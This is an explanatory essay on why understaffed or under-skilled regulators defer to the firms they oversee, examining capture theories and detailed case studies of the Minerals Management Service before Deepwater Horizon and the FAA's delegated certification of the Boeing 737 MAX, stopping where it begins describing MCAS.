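# Under-resourced regulators that defer to the firms they oversee

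## What it means for a regulator to defer to a firm

A regulator is a public body that checks whether private firms follow rules meant to protect other people, such as passengers, investors or patients. Most regulators have far fewer people than the industries they oversee, and much of what they know about a firm comes from the firm. This usually works well enough, but failures can be severe. Critics have blamed weak or over-friendly oversight for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and how long Bernard Madoff's investment fraud lasted. Governments that want to oversee advanced AI models face the same difficulty, and few people outside the developers have first-hand knowledge of the technology.

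Public debate about these failures often confuses deference with rubber-stamping, delegation and regulatory capture. Deference means accepting a firm's own data, analysis or judgement in place of an independent check. A health inspector defers when she relies on a restaurant's fridge-temperature log instead of measuring the temperature herself. Rubber-stamping means approving applications without a review that could find reasons to refuse them, as when a town's building office approves every set of plans on the day it arrives and nobody opens the structural drawings. Delegation is a legal arrangement under which a firm's employees or a private body perform checks on the regulator's behalf, as when a private garage carries out the government's annual roadworthiness test. Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away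 from those of the public. A hairdressers' licensing board is captured if established salons get it to double the required training hours, which keeps newcomers out.

These do not always occur together in practice. The inspector may be right to trust the log. A garage can be stricter than a civil servant would have been, and a captured agency can be large, busy and very well informed.

### Why regulators rely on firms at all

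The firm designed the product, ran the tests and kept the records. To learn all of this independently, a regulator would need something close to a second firm, with its own laboratories and engineers, at public expense. Some reliance on the firm is therefore sensible, provided that the regulator can check for itself when it chooses to. Health inspectors cannot watch every burger restaurant, but they know how to inspect one, so they can visit a sample and use the results to judge how far to trust the other restaurants' records. The possibility of a visit also gives restaurants that are not inspected this year a reason to keep honest records.

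The burger example comes from a footnote by John Downer, a sociologist of technology, who used it to show what aviation regulators lack. His working paper *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), which preceded his journal article *Trust and technology* (2010), examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. Downer concluded that the agency cannot really judge the aircraft, so it judges the people who build them.

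His argument starts with the test of whether a jet engine can survive swallowing birds. Testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Engines are expensive and the FAA can wreck only a limited number, so each shot has to represent the worst case. Somebody must then decide which part of the engine is most vulnerable and how fast the bird should be going. The FAA chose 200 knots, but critics pointed out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that 200 knots was more likely to put the heaviest slice of bird on the blade at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubted that this had ever been proven. Settling the question takes materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, and speed is only one setting in one test of one aircraft system.

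Downer concludes from examples like this that written rules never fully settle whether a design is safe. Engineers fill the gap with judgement gained from years of working closely with the technology. Regulators don't have that experience, and he thinks they would lack this "technical intimacy" even with infinite resources, so hiring more of them would not solve the problem. But even as outsiders, they can assess whether the people who did the work are competent and honest, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation. The FAA has long appointed engineers employed by the manufacturer, typically with 15 to 20 years' experience, to check compliance on its behalf. Through them it also hears industry gossip, including who is careful and which design is worrying people. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence told an interviewer that he made similar judgements about people, finding some groups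 within a single organisation that he "wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others perfectly fit for safety-critical work.

Downer's own evidence suggests that money would remove some of this barrier. He cites an internal FAA review from 1989, which found that staff knew too little about the flight management system of the Boeing 747-400 to contribute usefully to its testing requirements. In the branches that handled advanced computer systems, the FAA had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans. The share was lowest in branches for less innovative fields such as aircraft structures. If outsiders could not judge aircraft, structures should have been about as hard for them to judge as software. The agency had also not tried very hard to catch up. It identified 23 technical areas where it needed in-house specialists, got authority for 11 posts and filled 8. A later review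 by Congress's audit office looked at the training records of 90 certification engineers and found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Downer takes the training record as a sign that the agency's real work is managing people. It fits at least as well with an agency that never bought the expertise it could have had. The barrier is probably real for the newest systems, but Downer probably overstates it for older ones.

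Judging people also has a weakness, because it depends on bad news reaching the regulator. Downer thinks the FAA would probably notice if engineers who mattered had serious doubts about a design, but the manufacturer pays the engineers the FAA listens to. Official reviews of the arrangement have mostly dismissed this worry, arguing that a manufacturer wants safe aircraft as much as anybody. There is some evidence for that argument. After a string of accidents to the DC-10 in the 1970s and 80s, airlines around the world cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer still finds the argument incomplete. A manufacturer's survival can come close to depending on the success of a new model, and that pressure probably affects how much risk it will accept. Certification would also be unnecessary if self-interest were enough to make aircraft safe.

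### Hours, expertise and authority

"Under-resourced" can describe three quite different agencies.

An agency has a shortage of hours when its staff don't have enough time for all the applications or firms they handle. Its reviewers know what they ought to check and could say exactly what they would do with another week on a file, but they only have time to read the summary and sample an appendix because many more files are waiting.

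A shortage of expertise is harder to notice from inside the agency, which is much of what makes it dangerous. Staff cannot judge the technology or the business without the firm's help. The firm's engineers may answer every question in a meeting, but nobody on the government side can tell whether those were the right questions. Extra weeks would not help much, and a reviewer who cannot recognize a bad answer may even leave a longer meeting more confident.

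When a regulator is short of authority, someone on its staff sees the problem and writes a memo, but nothing happens because the law gives her no power to demand the documents or because her managers will not back her against the firm. An outsider who sees only the final approval might well assume that nobody noticed. Internal records are therefore important in judging these cases, because they can show that someone did.

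Each kind of shortage needs a different remedy. An agency short of staff time needs more posts. One short of expertise needs different people, probably on better pay, and one short of authority needs new law or new management. Doubling the headcount would do little for an agency whose staff already write good memos that nobody acts on.

The law around a decision also affects how much of a shortage the public sees. A default rule determines whether an activity may go ahead if the regulator does nothing. A learner driver may not drive alone until an examiner passes her, however long the queue. A street party in a town that requires only notice may go ahead unless the council objects. Either default can be combined with a review deadline, the time within which the regulator must decide. A missed deadline may legally count as approval or refusal, or may only embarrass the agency. Any of these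 arrangements can result in a wrongful approval, which lets through something unsafe, or a wrongful refusal, which stops something safe.

### Rival explanations for a lenient regulator

When an agency accepts a firm's word and the firm is wrong, the agency may have lacked the resources to check. The best-known alternative explanation is that the industry got what it wanted. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. He listed four things they seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and price-fixing. He tested this idea on the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. He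 expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads ran long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. Together, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and for less of it for six-wheel trucks.

Stigler was mostly describing industries that wanted more regulation to keep out competitors. A regulator that lets a dangerous product through is instead too lenient. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call the weakening of rules or enforcement for the industry's benefit "corrosive capture", and they think most recent complaints about capture are about this kind. The material motives can be the same for both kinds. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it oversees, legislators whom the industry supports may put pressure on it, and its staff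 may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry.

A regulator can come to see things the industry's way without being bought. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators favour people they identify with, look up to or know socially. He cited laboratory and field experiments in support. In one, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. These experiments show that the tendencies exist, but they cannot show that the tendencies decided any particular ruling on bank capital. Kwak accepted that in most cases this will be impossible to prove.

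The volume of information can have a similar effect even on staff who feel no sympathy for the industry. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic substances. The law requires the agency to consider everything it is sent but doesn't require submissions to be brief. Groups with money can keep sending comments, memoranda and petitions until poorer groups drop out and officials can no longer keep up. Wagner argued that this happens even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the senders don't intend to manipulate anyone. The problem could be worse in licensing, where often only one party is well informed, but her evidence covers only rulemaking, where several sides compete for attention.

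Conflicting mandates are a more mundane explanation that observers easily overlook. If a legislature tells one agency both to promote an activity and to police it, officials who go easy on firms may be doing the promotion half of their job. A duty can also be no agency's main responsibility. Kwak notes that before 2010 none of the main US bank regulators had consumer protection as its primary mandate; they were responsible for things like the soundness of banks and the deposit insurance fund. A bank examiner who paid little attention to unfair fees was not necessarily trying to favor the banks.

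The last of the five explanations is lack of capacity, meaning the officials would have checked if they had been able to. All five can lead to the same approval, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the agency reached its decision.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by interest | Records of the firm pressing for the outcome; officials who stood to gain; skipped checks that would have cost almost nothing | Firms with no influence got the same easy treatment |
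| Shared outlook | Staff with time and skill believed insiders and dismissed outsiders who had equally good evidence | Staff doubted the firm and put their doubts in writing |
| Volume of information | The decisive fact sat unread in a huge file | Short, clear warnings fared no better |
| Conflicting mandates | Managers cited revenue, output or speed when they overruled a check | Staff deferred just as much where no second duty was in play |
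| Lack of capacity | Errors rise with workload or technical novelty and fall when the agency gains staff or skills | Reviewers had the time and the skill and still did not look |

Real cases rarely fit one row. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that they have several causes, any of which might have been enough. Carpenter and Moss respond with a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted effectively to bring it about. Carpenter has suggested in the online magazine ProMarket that one might start from the statutes Congress has passed to define the public interest. A motive is not enough under this standard, and neither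 is a benefit to firms, because almost any rule benefits somebody and an industry can also gain from drift, coincidence or an honest mistake.

Carpenter and Moss apply this even to capture theorists' favourite document. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to get the new federal railroad commission abolished, because it would in time adopt "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows that an interested lawyer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

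Carpenter and Moss admit that the strict test will miss some real capture, because firms seldom record their intentions. Some cases also fall between capture and lack of capacity. An industry that wants weak oversight does not have to win over any inspectors if it can persuade legislators to keep the inspectorate small. The inspectors would then be honest and overworked, and the evidence inside the agency would all suggest a lack of capacity. An investigator would have to look at who argued over the agency's budget to find the capture.

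## The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was the bureau of the US Interior Department that leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, approved drilling and inspected the rigs. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of a BP well named Macondo, 49 miles off the coast of Louisiana, and the rig drilling it, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico.

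After the spill, investigators examined the agency's permit files and questioned its staff, leaving better evidence than usual of how a regulator made its decisions. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, published a separate account of the well, the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). Inside the Interior Department, a joint team interviewed more than 140 employees and sent surveys to nearly 400. That work led to both the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) and the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010). Because these two reports share their evidence, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

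MMS ran leasing, permitting and enforcement in a single programme of about 900 people under one associate director, according to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). A separate programme collected the revenue. Petroleum News reported that federal oil and gas leases brought in about $13 billion a year. The National Commission concluded that MMS had a built-in financial incentive to promote drilling, in tension with its duty to keep drilling safe.

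About 600 of the agency's staff ran its operations in the Gulf. Roughly a fifth of them worked in five district offices, where a few engineers reviewed permits. The New Orleans district handled 25 to 30 percent of all Gulf permits and had one drilling engineer to review them. That engineer reviewed several hundred permits a year, or one or two every working day, including those for the Macondo well.

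### What MMS checked at Macondo

BP first needed approval for its exploration plan, which described where and how it intended to drill. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act gave the Interior Department 30 days to decide. A detailed environmental review usually takes many months, which made exemptions attractive. MMS approved the Macondo plan under a "categorical exclusion", a standing exemption from detailed review for kinds of activity that an agency has judged unlikely to do significant harm.

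The agency also relied on BP to estimate the size of a possible spill and plan the response. BP gave MMS a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, about three times the rate at which Macondo eventually leaked (Process Engineering, *US agencies now in Deepwater*, 2010). MMS nonetheless accepted a BP spill response plan that did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout (The Denver Post, 2010). The plan listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals, though none live there, which suggests that nobody at the agency had read it closely.

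BP then applied for a permit to drill. It had to supply charts predicting the pressure of the fluids in the rock at each depth and the pressure at which the rock would crack. A driller tries to keep the pressure in the well between the two, because too little lets oil and gas in and too much breaks the rock. Bartlit's team found that MMS staff reviewed predicted hazards at shallow depths but did not review the data in these charts or compare them with results from neighbouring wells. Nobody at MMS knew of any application that the agency had rejected because of doubtful predictions about the rock.

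The rules on well design covered only the basics, and staff read their own job narrowly. In several instances, officials who handled the Macondo well saw a risk in BP's design, or an advantage in something BP had left out, and did not raise it. They said their role was to check compliance with specific rules, not to give design advice. One said he might get the blame if he recommended for or against a design and it caused problems. Additional staff who understood the job in the same way would probably have kept quiet too.

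Even a clear rule achieved little when the application omitted a number needed to check compliance. Crews pump cement around the steel casing of a well to seal out oil and gas. MMS staff said they routinely policed only one cementing rule, which required the cement around the final casing to reach at least 500 feet above the highest layer containing oil or gas. BP's applications gave the planned top of the cement but not the depth of that layer, so the reviewer could hardly calculate the distance between them.

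BP filed three versions of its plan for the final casing on April 14 and 15, and MMS approved all three. The first gave the width as 7 inches on one page and 9 inches on another, while the diagram showed a pipe that tapered from one to the other. The second left out a 9-inch liner that BP had already installed. All three gave a cement volume equal to about 26 barrels, although BP meant to pump 60 and 26 would have fallen far short of the 500-foot rule. None of the errors proved consequential, but they suggest that no one was reading the plans closely.

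Before a rig leaves a well that the company plans to return to, the crew sets a cement plug near the top. Regulations required the top of that plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. On April 16 BP asked MMS for permission to put it about 3,000 feet down, and gave its reasons in 40 words. Officials could grant such a "departure" from the rules only if the alternative was at least as safe. MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

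The official responsible told Bartlit's team that he had spoken to BP and learned that the company needed the depth to fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the casing in place at the wellhead. He admitted that he had no training or expertise in lockdown sleeves. Nobody at MMS addressed the plan's reliance on a single barrier, how far the crew would lower the pressure holding back the oil when it replaced heavy drilling fluid with seawater, or whether BP could fit the sleeve some other way.

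MMS did sometimes refuse requests. It let BP test parts of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, at lower pressures than the rules prescribed, which was normal in the industry. But when BP asked in March 2010 to postpone a scheduled test so that the crew could install casing first, MMS rejected the request, a decision that required little judgment because the test date was fixed.

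MMS regulations did not require a negative pressure test for any well. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to find out whether oil or gas leaks in. The company representatives and industry experts whom Bartlit's team consulted all thought it crucial for a well like Macondo. BP told the agency that it would run one, and it did, but the crew misread the result. The Commission considered this error a major contributor to the blowout, in a passage that a law blog reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

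MMS inspected the rig on April 1, less than three weeks before the explosion. Its regulations required companies to take blowout preventers apart for inspection every three to five years. Parts of the rig's blowout preventer had gone almost ten years without recertification, and both the rig crew and BP's managers on shore knew that it was out of compliance. The MMS inspection record did not mention the violation, and the standard checklist that inspectors used had no entry for that rule.

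### Rules borrowed from the industry

The rule on taking the blowout preventer apart came from a recommended practice of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, which MMS had written into its own regulations. The industry's standard was demanding enough in this case, but MMS failed to check that it was followed.

In other areas the API's influence seems to have weakened oversight. The Commission called the API's role in developing safety standards "dominant", according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011). In 1993 the institute published guidance on managing safety offshore. *API is compromised says deepwater report*, a digest of the Commission's findings by the advocacy group Oil Change International, notes that the first edition lacked a key element of standard safety management and did not cover drilling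 rigs. The Interior Department made a safety management system mandatory only after the spill, almost two decades after Britain had adopted the approach. The API had also opposed changes to the incident-reporting rule that would have helped the agency spot risks.

Borrowed standards can also reflect a shortage of expertise. A regulator that cannot write a technical rule must adopt the industry's or have no rule, and MMS often had none. Its regulations did not mention foamed cement, which has gas mixed into it, and BP did not have to tell the agency that the crew at Macondo was using it. Mary Kendall, the Interior Department's acting inspector general, told a congressional hearing in June 2010 that MMS relied heavily on companies to report accurately on their own operations, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*.

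### The workload of the permit engineers

A company needs approval to repair, alter or plug a well it has already drilled. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose 71 percent, from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. An employee told the Inspector General's team that hurricanes were probably the reason. Plugging an intact well costs about $100,000, but repairing and plugging one that a storm has damaged costs $10 million to $15 million, so companies had begun to plug vulnerable wells in advance.

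By the summer of 2010 the district was receiving ten more applications for work on existing wells each week than it could process. The engineer in charge of them estimated the backlog at 400, or about two months' work. Managers assigned him an extra hour every weekday as well as weekend work, which left him unable to attend training or take leave. A different employee, the drilling engineer, handled BP's permits for Macondo. The figures therefore show that the office was under strain, but not how long the drilling engineer had for each application.

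Of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf region had approved since 2005, 675, or 20 percent, included at least one departure from the regulations. Some departures had good reasons, such as removing a safety hazard. Others let companies test the blind shear rams, the blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well, every 14 days instead of every 7. The Inspector General's team could not tell whether those companies had an operational need or only wanted to save time, because applicants often left out the justification that the regulations required.

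Oil companies work around the clock, so each district kept an engineer on call at night. The New Orleans district received 15 to 20 night calls a week. For security reasons, on-call engineers were told not to open the permit database from home. One engineer said he wrote down what the caller told him and made an educated guess without a technical drawing. He thought this usually worked well.

Some companies exploited the arrangement by calling other districts until they found an engineer who would agree. Investigators described one case in which a company asked New Orleans for a departure, was told to wait, and then got approval from the Houma district office. The New Orleans engineer refused again, but the company went ahead anyway, and the agency shut the facility down the next day. This happened during the drilling suspension that followed the spill, so at least one company was still trying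 the tactic when the agency was under the closest scrutiny in its history. A shared log of refusals might have stopped the practice, but more engineers in each district would not have.

### The inspectors

The Gulf region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities, or one for every 55. The inspectors were also responsible for about 100 drilling rigs. The Pacific region had five inspectors for 23 facilities.

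The law required the agency to inspect every facility once a year. In 2008, two Gulf districts began inspecting facilities they considered low-risk only every other year, to free time for the rest. The agency meant to rely on companies to inspect themselves in the years between, but it did not require them to submit the results.

Fewer than 3 percent of inspections in the Gulf in 2009 were unannounced, compared with 92 percent in the Pacific. Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities, and helicopter pilots had to call ahead before landing. Inspectors reported that some companies stopped work until the visit was over.

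Only 39 percent of MMS inspectors thought they had received enough training to do the job well. MMS had no certificate or exam for inspectors, and a new inspector might start working alone after two months or two and a half years, depending on the office. Some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, ran a training programme that lasted more than a year and ended in an exam. One MMS inspector who took it said they had "learned more in that 1 year than in 9 years with MMS".

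The Inspector General's office said that industry paid significantly more but gave no figures. Bartlit found that BP's more senior drilling staff earned over $200,000, with annual bonuses above $100,000. An ordinary MMS inspector could rise no higher than grade 11 on the 15-grade federal scale. These are different jobs, so the comparison exaggerates the pay gap that any one person would face.

The agency's own decisions made inspectors harder to recruit. Management had decided that inspector posts were not difficult to fill, which made inspectors ineligible for help with student loans. The agency's workforce plan listed contracting and human resources specialists as critical to its mission, but did not list inspectors.

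Inspectors also had too little authority. They could issue a formal notice of a violation, but the company could ask the district manager to withdraw it, and an inspector who disagreed with the withdrawal had no effective way to challenge it. Workers on the platforms would say things like "there goes my bonus". One new inspector issued several notices on his first day on a platform, and before he was back in the office, the company had phoned to complain that he was rude and unprofessional. In the survey, 42 percent of inspectors said that headquarters did not give them enough direction and support, and 33 percent said the same of their district managers.

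The agency's penalties also gave it little leverage. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, while many companies spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run a facility. The agency issued 2,298 notices in 2009 and referred 87 of them for a possible fine. One company received 1,171 notices in five years.

Seven months after the explosion, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that companies had overruled inspectors and that the inspectors' own managers had undermined them, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Michael Bromwich, whom the administration had brought in to run the agency, objected to critics' portrayal of his staff. He accepted that inspections had weaknesses but said these were systemic and not the inspectors' fault. The surveys largely support both accounts.

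### How much staffing explains

The Inspector General found no evidence that the heavier workload had led to improper approvals, but this finding is weak because the investigators could not always tell which approvals were improper. They concluded that engineers had approved departures without proper justification, and that nobody could judge whether an approval was appropriate if the application gave no reasons. They also warned that fatigue and pressure from companies made mistakes more likely.

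The consulting firm LMI told MMS in 2007 that the agency's staffing had fallen by 36 percent since 1983, while leasing had tripled and oil production had nearly tripled since 1982. The work also became harder as the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. The National Commission concluded that MMS lacked the resources, technical training and petroleum engineering experience it needed.

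The oversight failure at Macondo looks more like a lack of expertise than a lack of time. With another afternoon, the reviewer would probably have caught the mismatched casing sizes, but these did no harm. He still would not have known about lockdown sleeves, though he might have had time to call someone who did. The rules did not mention a negative pressure test, so staff could not have enforced one however much time they had. Bartlit's team concluded that more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout.

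The Pacific region worked under the same law and headquarters as the Gulf region but had far more inspectors per facility. Its inspectors had written procedures, carried laptops and made unannounced visits to each facility every other month, which supports the view that understaffing weakened inspections in the Gulf. The Pacific region's engineers, however, were too busy to complete their own studies of the oil fields and had to rely on the companies' interpretations. This is about as direct a link between understaffing and deference as the investigators found. The comparison between the regions is rough, partly because most of the Pacific coast was closed to new drilling, so staff there faced much less pressure to keep permits moving.

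Christopher Carrigan's *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, argues that conflicting mandates and political priorities explain more about MMS than capture does. On this view, the agency mostly did what elected officials had asked, which was to open the deep Gulf to drilling and bring in revenue. The National Commission's findings partly support this view. It blamed industry, members of Congress and several administrations as well as MMS, saying they had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight and the money to pay for it.

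Carrigan's argument explains decisions by the agency's leaders well, such as a workforce plan that did not count inspectors as critical. It explains less about the official who approved the deep plug. He seems to have believed what BP told him, and nothing he told investigators suggests he was thinking about federal revenue. The inspectors' complaints about their managers could reflect conflicting mandates, but they could equally reflect the managers' wish to avoid angry phone calls.

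The case for capture is weakest on ethical misconduct, where the public first looked for it. Earlier inquiries had found that some MMS offices broke ethics rules, but Bartlit's team found no evidence that ethical lapses played any part in the blowout. Personal ties between inspectors and the industry were close in the Gulf. One inspector landed on a platform to find that the company had flown in his brother to deal with him, and he refused to do the inspection while his brother was present. The case is stronger for industry influence over the rules, because the API openly opposed a change that would have given the regulator more information. If industry also helped keep the agency's budget down, the staffing and capture explanations overlap.

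### The same staff after the spill

The engineer with the backlog of 400 applications told investigators that it had grown since the explosion because the office was reviewing applications more closely. This is one person's account, but it is informative because the office had much the same staff as before.

Approvals of new deepwater wells changed more sharply, but the cause is less certain. The administration suspended deepwater drilling after the spill. One of its internal analyses assumed that drilling could restart on January 1, 2011, according to the House Oversight Committee (2012), whose staff were highly critical of the administration. The administration lifted the suspension in late 2010 but had not approved a new deepwater permit by February 2011, as AAPG Explorer's *Disaster unmitigated* complained. Critics called this delay the "permitorium", and it lasted until a judge ordered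 the department to act on five applications. New safety rules and political caution caused some of the delay, so more careful review by a small staff cannot explain all of it.

The slowdown still counts against the idea that a staff shortage naturally leads to approval. The number of engineers limited how much reviewing the district could do in a week, but they could either review everything quickly or review some of it carefully. Before April 2010, companies complained about slow permits, and careless approvals usually had no consequences. After the explosion, a careless approval could end a career.

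More careful reading did not give MMS the expertise it lacked. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee BP's struggle to contain the well, and that one of them compared the experience to standing in a hurricane.

### The reorganization

Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, abolished MMS in June 2010 and moved its work to a temporary successor. He gave revenue collection to a separate office that October. The department later divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which issues drilling permits and inspects rigs. New rules required negative pressure tests and made companies submit their test procedures in advance. Salazar also pledged $29 million for enforcement and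 for hiring and better training inspectors. Officials hoped to add hundreds of inspectors to the 60 or so they had.

Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that the Commission called the first stage of the reorganization a "significant improvement" but said deeper problems remained. The House Oversight Committee's staff thought it was hasty. They objected that the department had announced it less than a month after the spill and that it did not address important recommendations from the agency's own employees and from auditors.

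Separating safety inspectors from the people who sell leases directly addresses the problem of conflicting mandates. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, cited precedents in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), including the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and of Britain's offshore safety division. But reorganization does not teach staff about equipment such as lockdown sleeves or raise engineers' salaries, and six years after the blowout the board still had what it called "critical" concerns about BSEE's drilling permits.

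## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA formally delegates many of its safety checks to aircraft manufacturers' employees, whereas MMS relied on oil companies informally. Boeing's 737 MAX went through the FAA's system between 2012 and 2017. On October 29, 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

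On both aircraft, false readings from a sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, whose manual did not mention the software, tried to pull up.

Two of the official inquiries differ sharply in tone. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and received about 600,000 pages of records. The transportation secretary had meanwhile appointed five aviation experts to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, which met officials and companies for six months. In its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the panel called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and said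 that its job was not to find fault. Its report is the better guide to how certification works, but the House investigators learned far more about what people inside Boeing knew.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A new airliner needs three kinds of certificate: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirming that the individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Nobody may operate an aircraft until the FAA has finished this process, so the default is refusal.

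To get a type certificate, the company first briefs the FAA on its design. The two sides settle which regulations apply, and the company submits plans for analyses, tests and inspections. The company must use these to show that the aircraft complies, and the FAA must find that it does. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft before a final board meets to issue the certificate. The process usually takes five to eight years, and it took five for the MAX.

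Boeing asked the FAA to amend the type certificate it had held for the 737 since 1967 instead of applying for a new one. This limited the review to parts that had changed and parts that the changes affected. The Special Committee asked a wide range of people in the FAA, industry and unions whether a new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and reported that the experts all said no. It did concede that the FAA should look harder at the combined effect on a crew of many changes made over decades.

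An amended certificate also lets a manufacturer follow an older version of a rule if the FAA agrees that meeting the current one would be impractical. Boeing used this exception to leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. New designs had commonly included one since 1982, and the 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding the system would be impractical and expensive. The House committee thought it might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits. Boeing had made its judgement openly, so missing information cannot explain why the FAA deferred to it.

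### How delegation grew

Delegation is older than the FAA. The government's aviation branch appointed private doctors as medical examiners in 1927, and after a 1938 law it began to appoint engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners as well. In 1956 it delegated authority to a whole manufacturer for the first time. Congress questioned the system in 1973, when Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves", but did not change it. The current arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 rule. Boeing adopted it in 2009. In laws passed in 2012 and 2018, Congress directed the FAA to delegate more.

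The FAA delegated certification work mainly because it lacked the staff to do it all itself. At the time of the Special Committee's review, its certification service had about 1,340 staff, and about 7,500 private individuals and organizations could act on its behalf. The committee warned that without delegation, or many more technical staff, the agency would "suppress industry under a regulatory backlog". Such backlogs usually develop when an agency is short of staff time and nothing can go ahead without its approval.

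### Organization Designation Authorization

Under the older system that Downer described, the FAA appoints each engineer itself, and an FAA advisor monitors and rates the work. An ODA instead authorizes the company as a whole. Boeing selects the members of its ODA unit, while the FAA sets the qualifications, such as eight years of increasingly responsible engineering work, and oversees the appointment process. Boeing also pays the members, as the aviation blog View from the Wing points out in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. While they perform delegated work, they legally represent the FAA, and Boeing must not interfere with them or give them conflicting duties.

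The FAA had already delegated much of the checking, and with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) it also delegated the choice of who does it. If Downer is right that the FAA mostly judges people because it cannot judge aircraft, giving up that choice was a larger change than it looks.

The FAA keeps some powers for itself. ODA members may not grant exemptions, approve departures from policy or accept an alternative as equally safe. They also may not approve unproven technology or write special conditions, which are rules for a novel feature on one aircraft. How closely the FAA examines a feature therefore depends partly on whether it counts as new, and the agency relies heavily on the manufacturer's early description to decide that.

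The MAX project had 93 detailed certification plans. The FAA initially kept 58 of them, or 62 percent, and delegated the other 35. It also kept 67 of the 129 flight test plans. As the project went on and the FAA became more comfortable with the design, it delegated more of the certification plans. The Special Committee called this typical of a large project but did not give the final share delegated. Under the FAA's own instructions, its direct involvement adds less value the more it trusts the company's people.

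Boeing had 1,399 ODA members when the Special Committee wrote its report, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. An FAA team drawn mainly from an office near Seattle supervised them and carried out a detailed audit every two years. View from the Wing roughly estimates that the FAA had about 400 certification engineers, with historically fewer than 100 assigned directly to Boeing, while Boeing had 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. If those figures are about right, there were at least ten ODA engineers for every FAA engineer assigned directly to Boeing, and the FAA engineers also had to review the plans the FAA had retained.

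### MCAS from first design to certification

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, which brings the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, when the aircraft seems to be pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Boeing meant it to act only in rare situations when a pilot was flying by hand.

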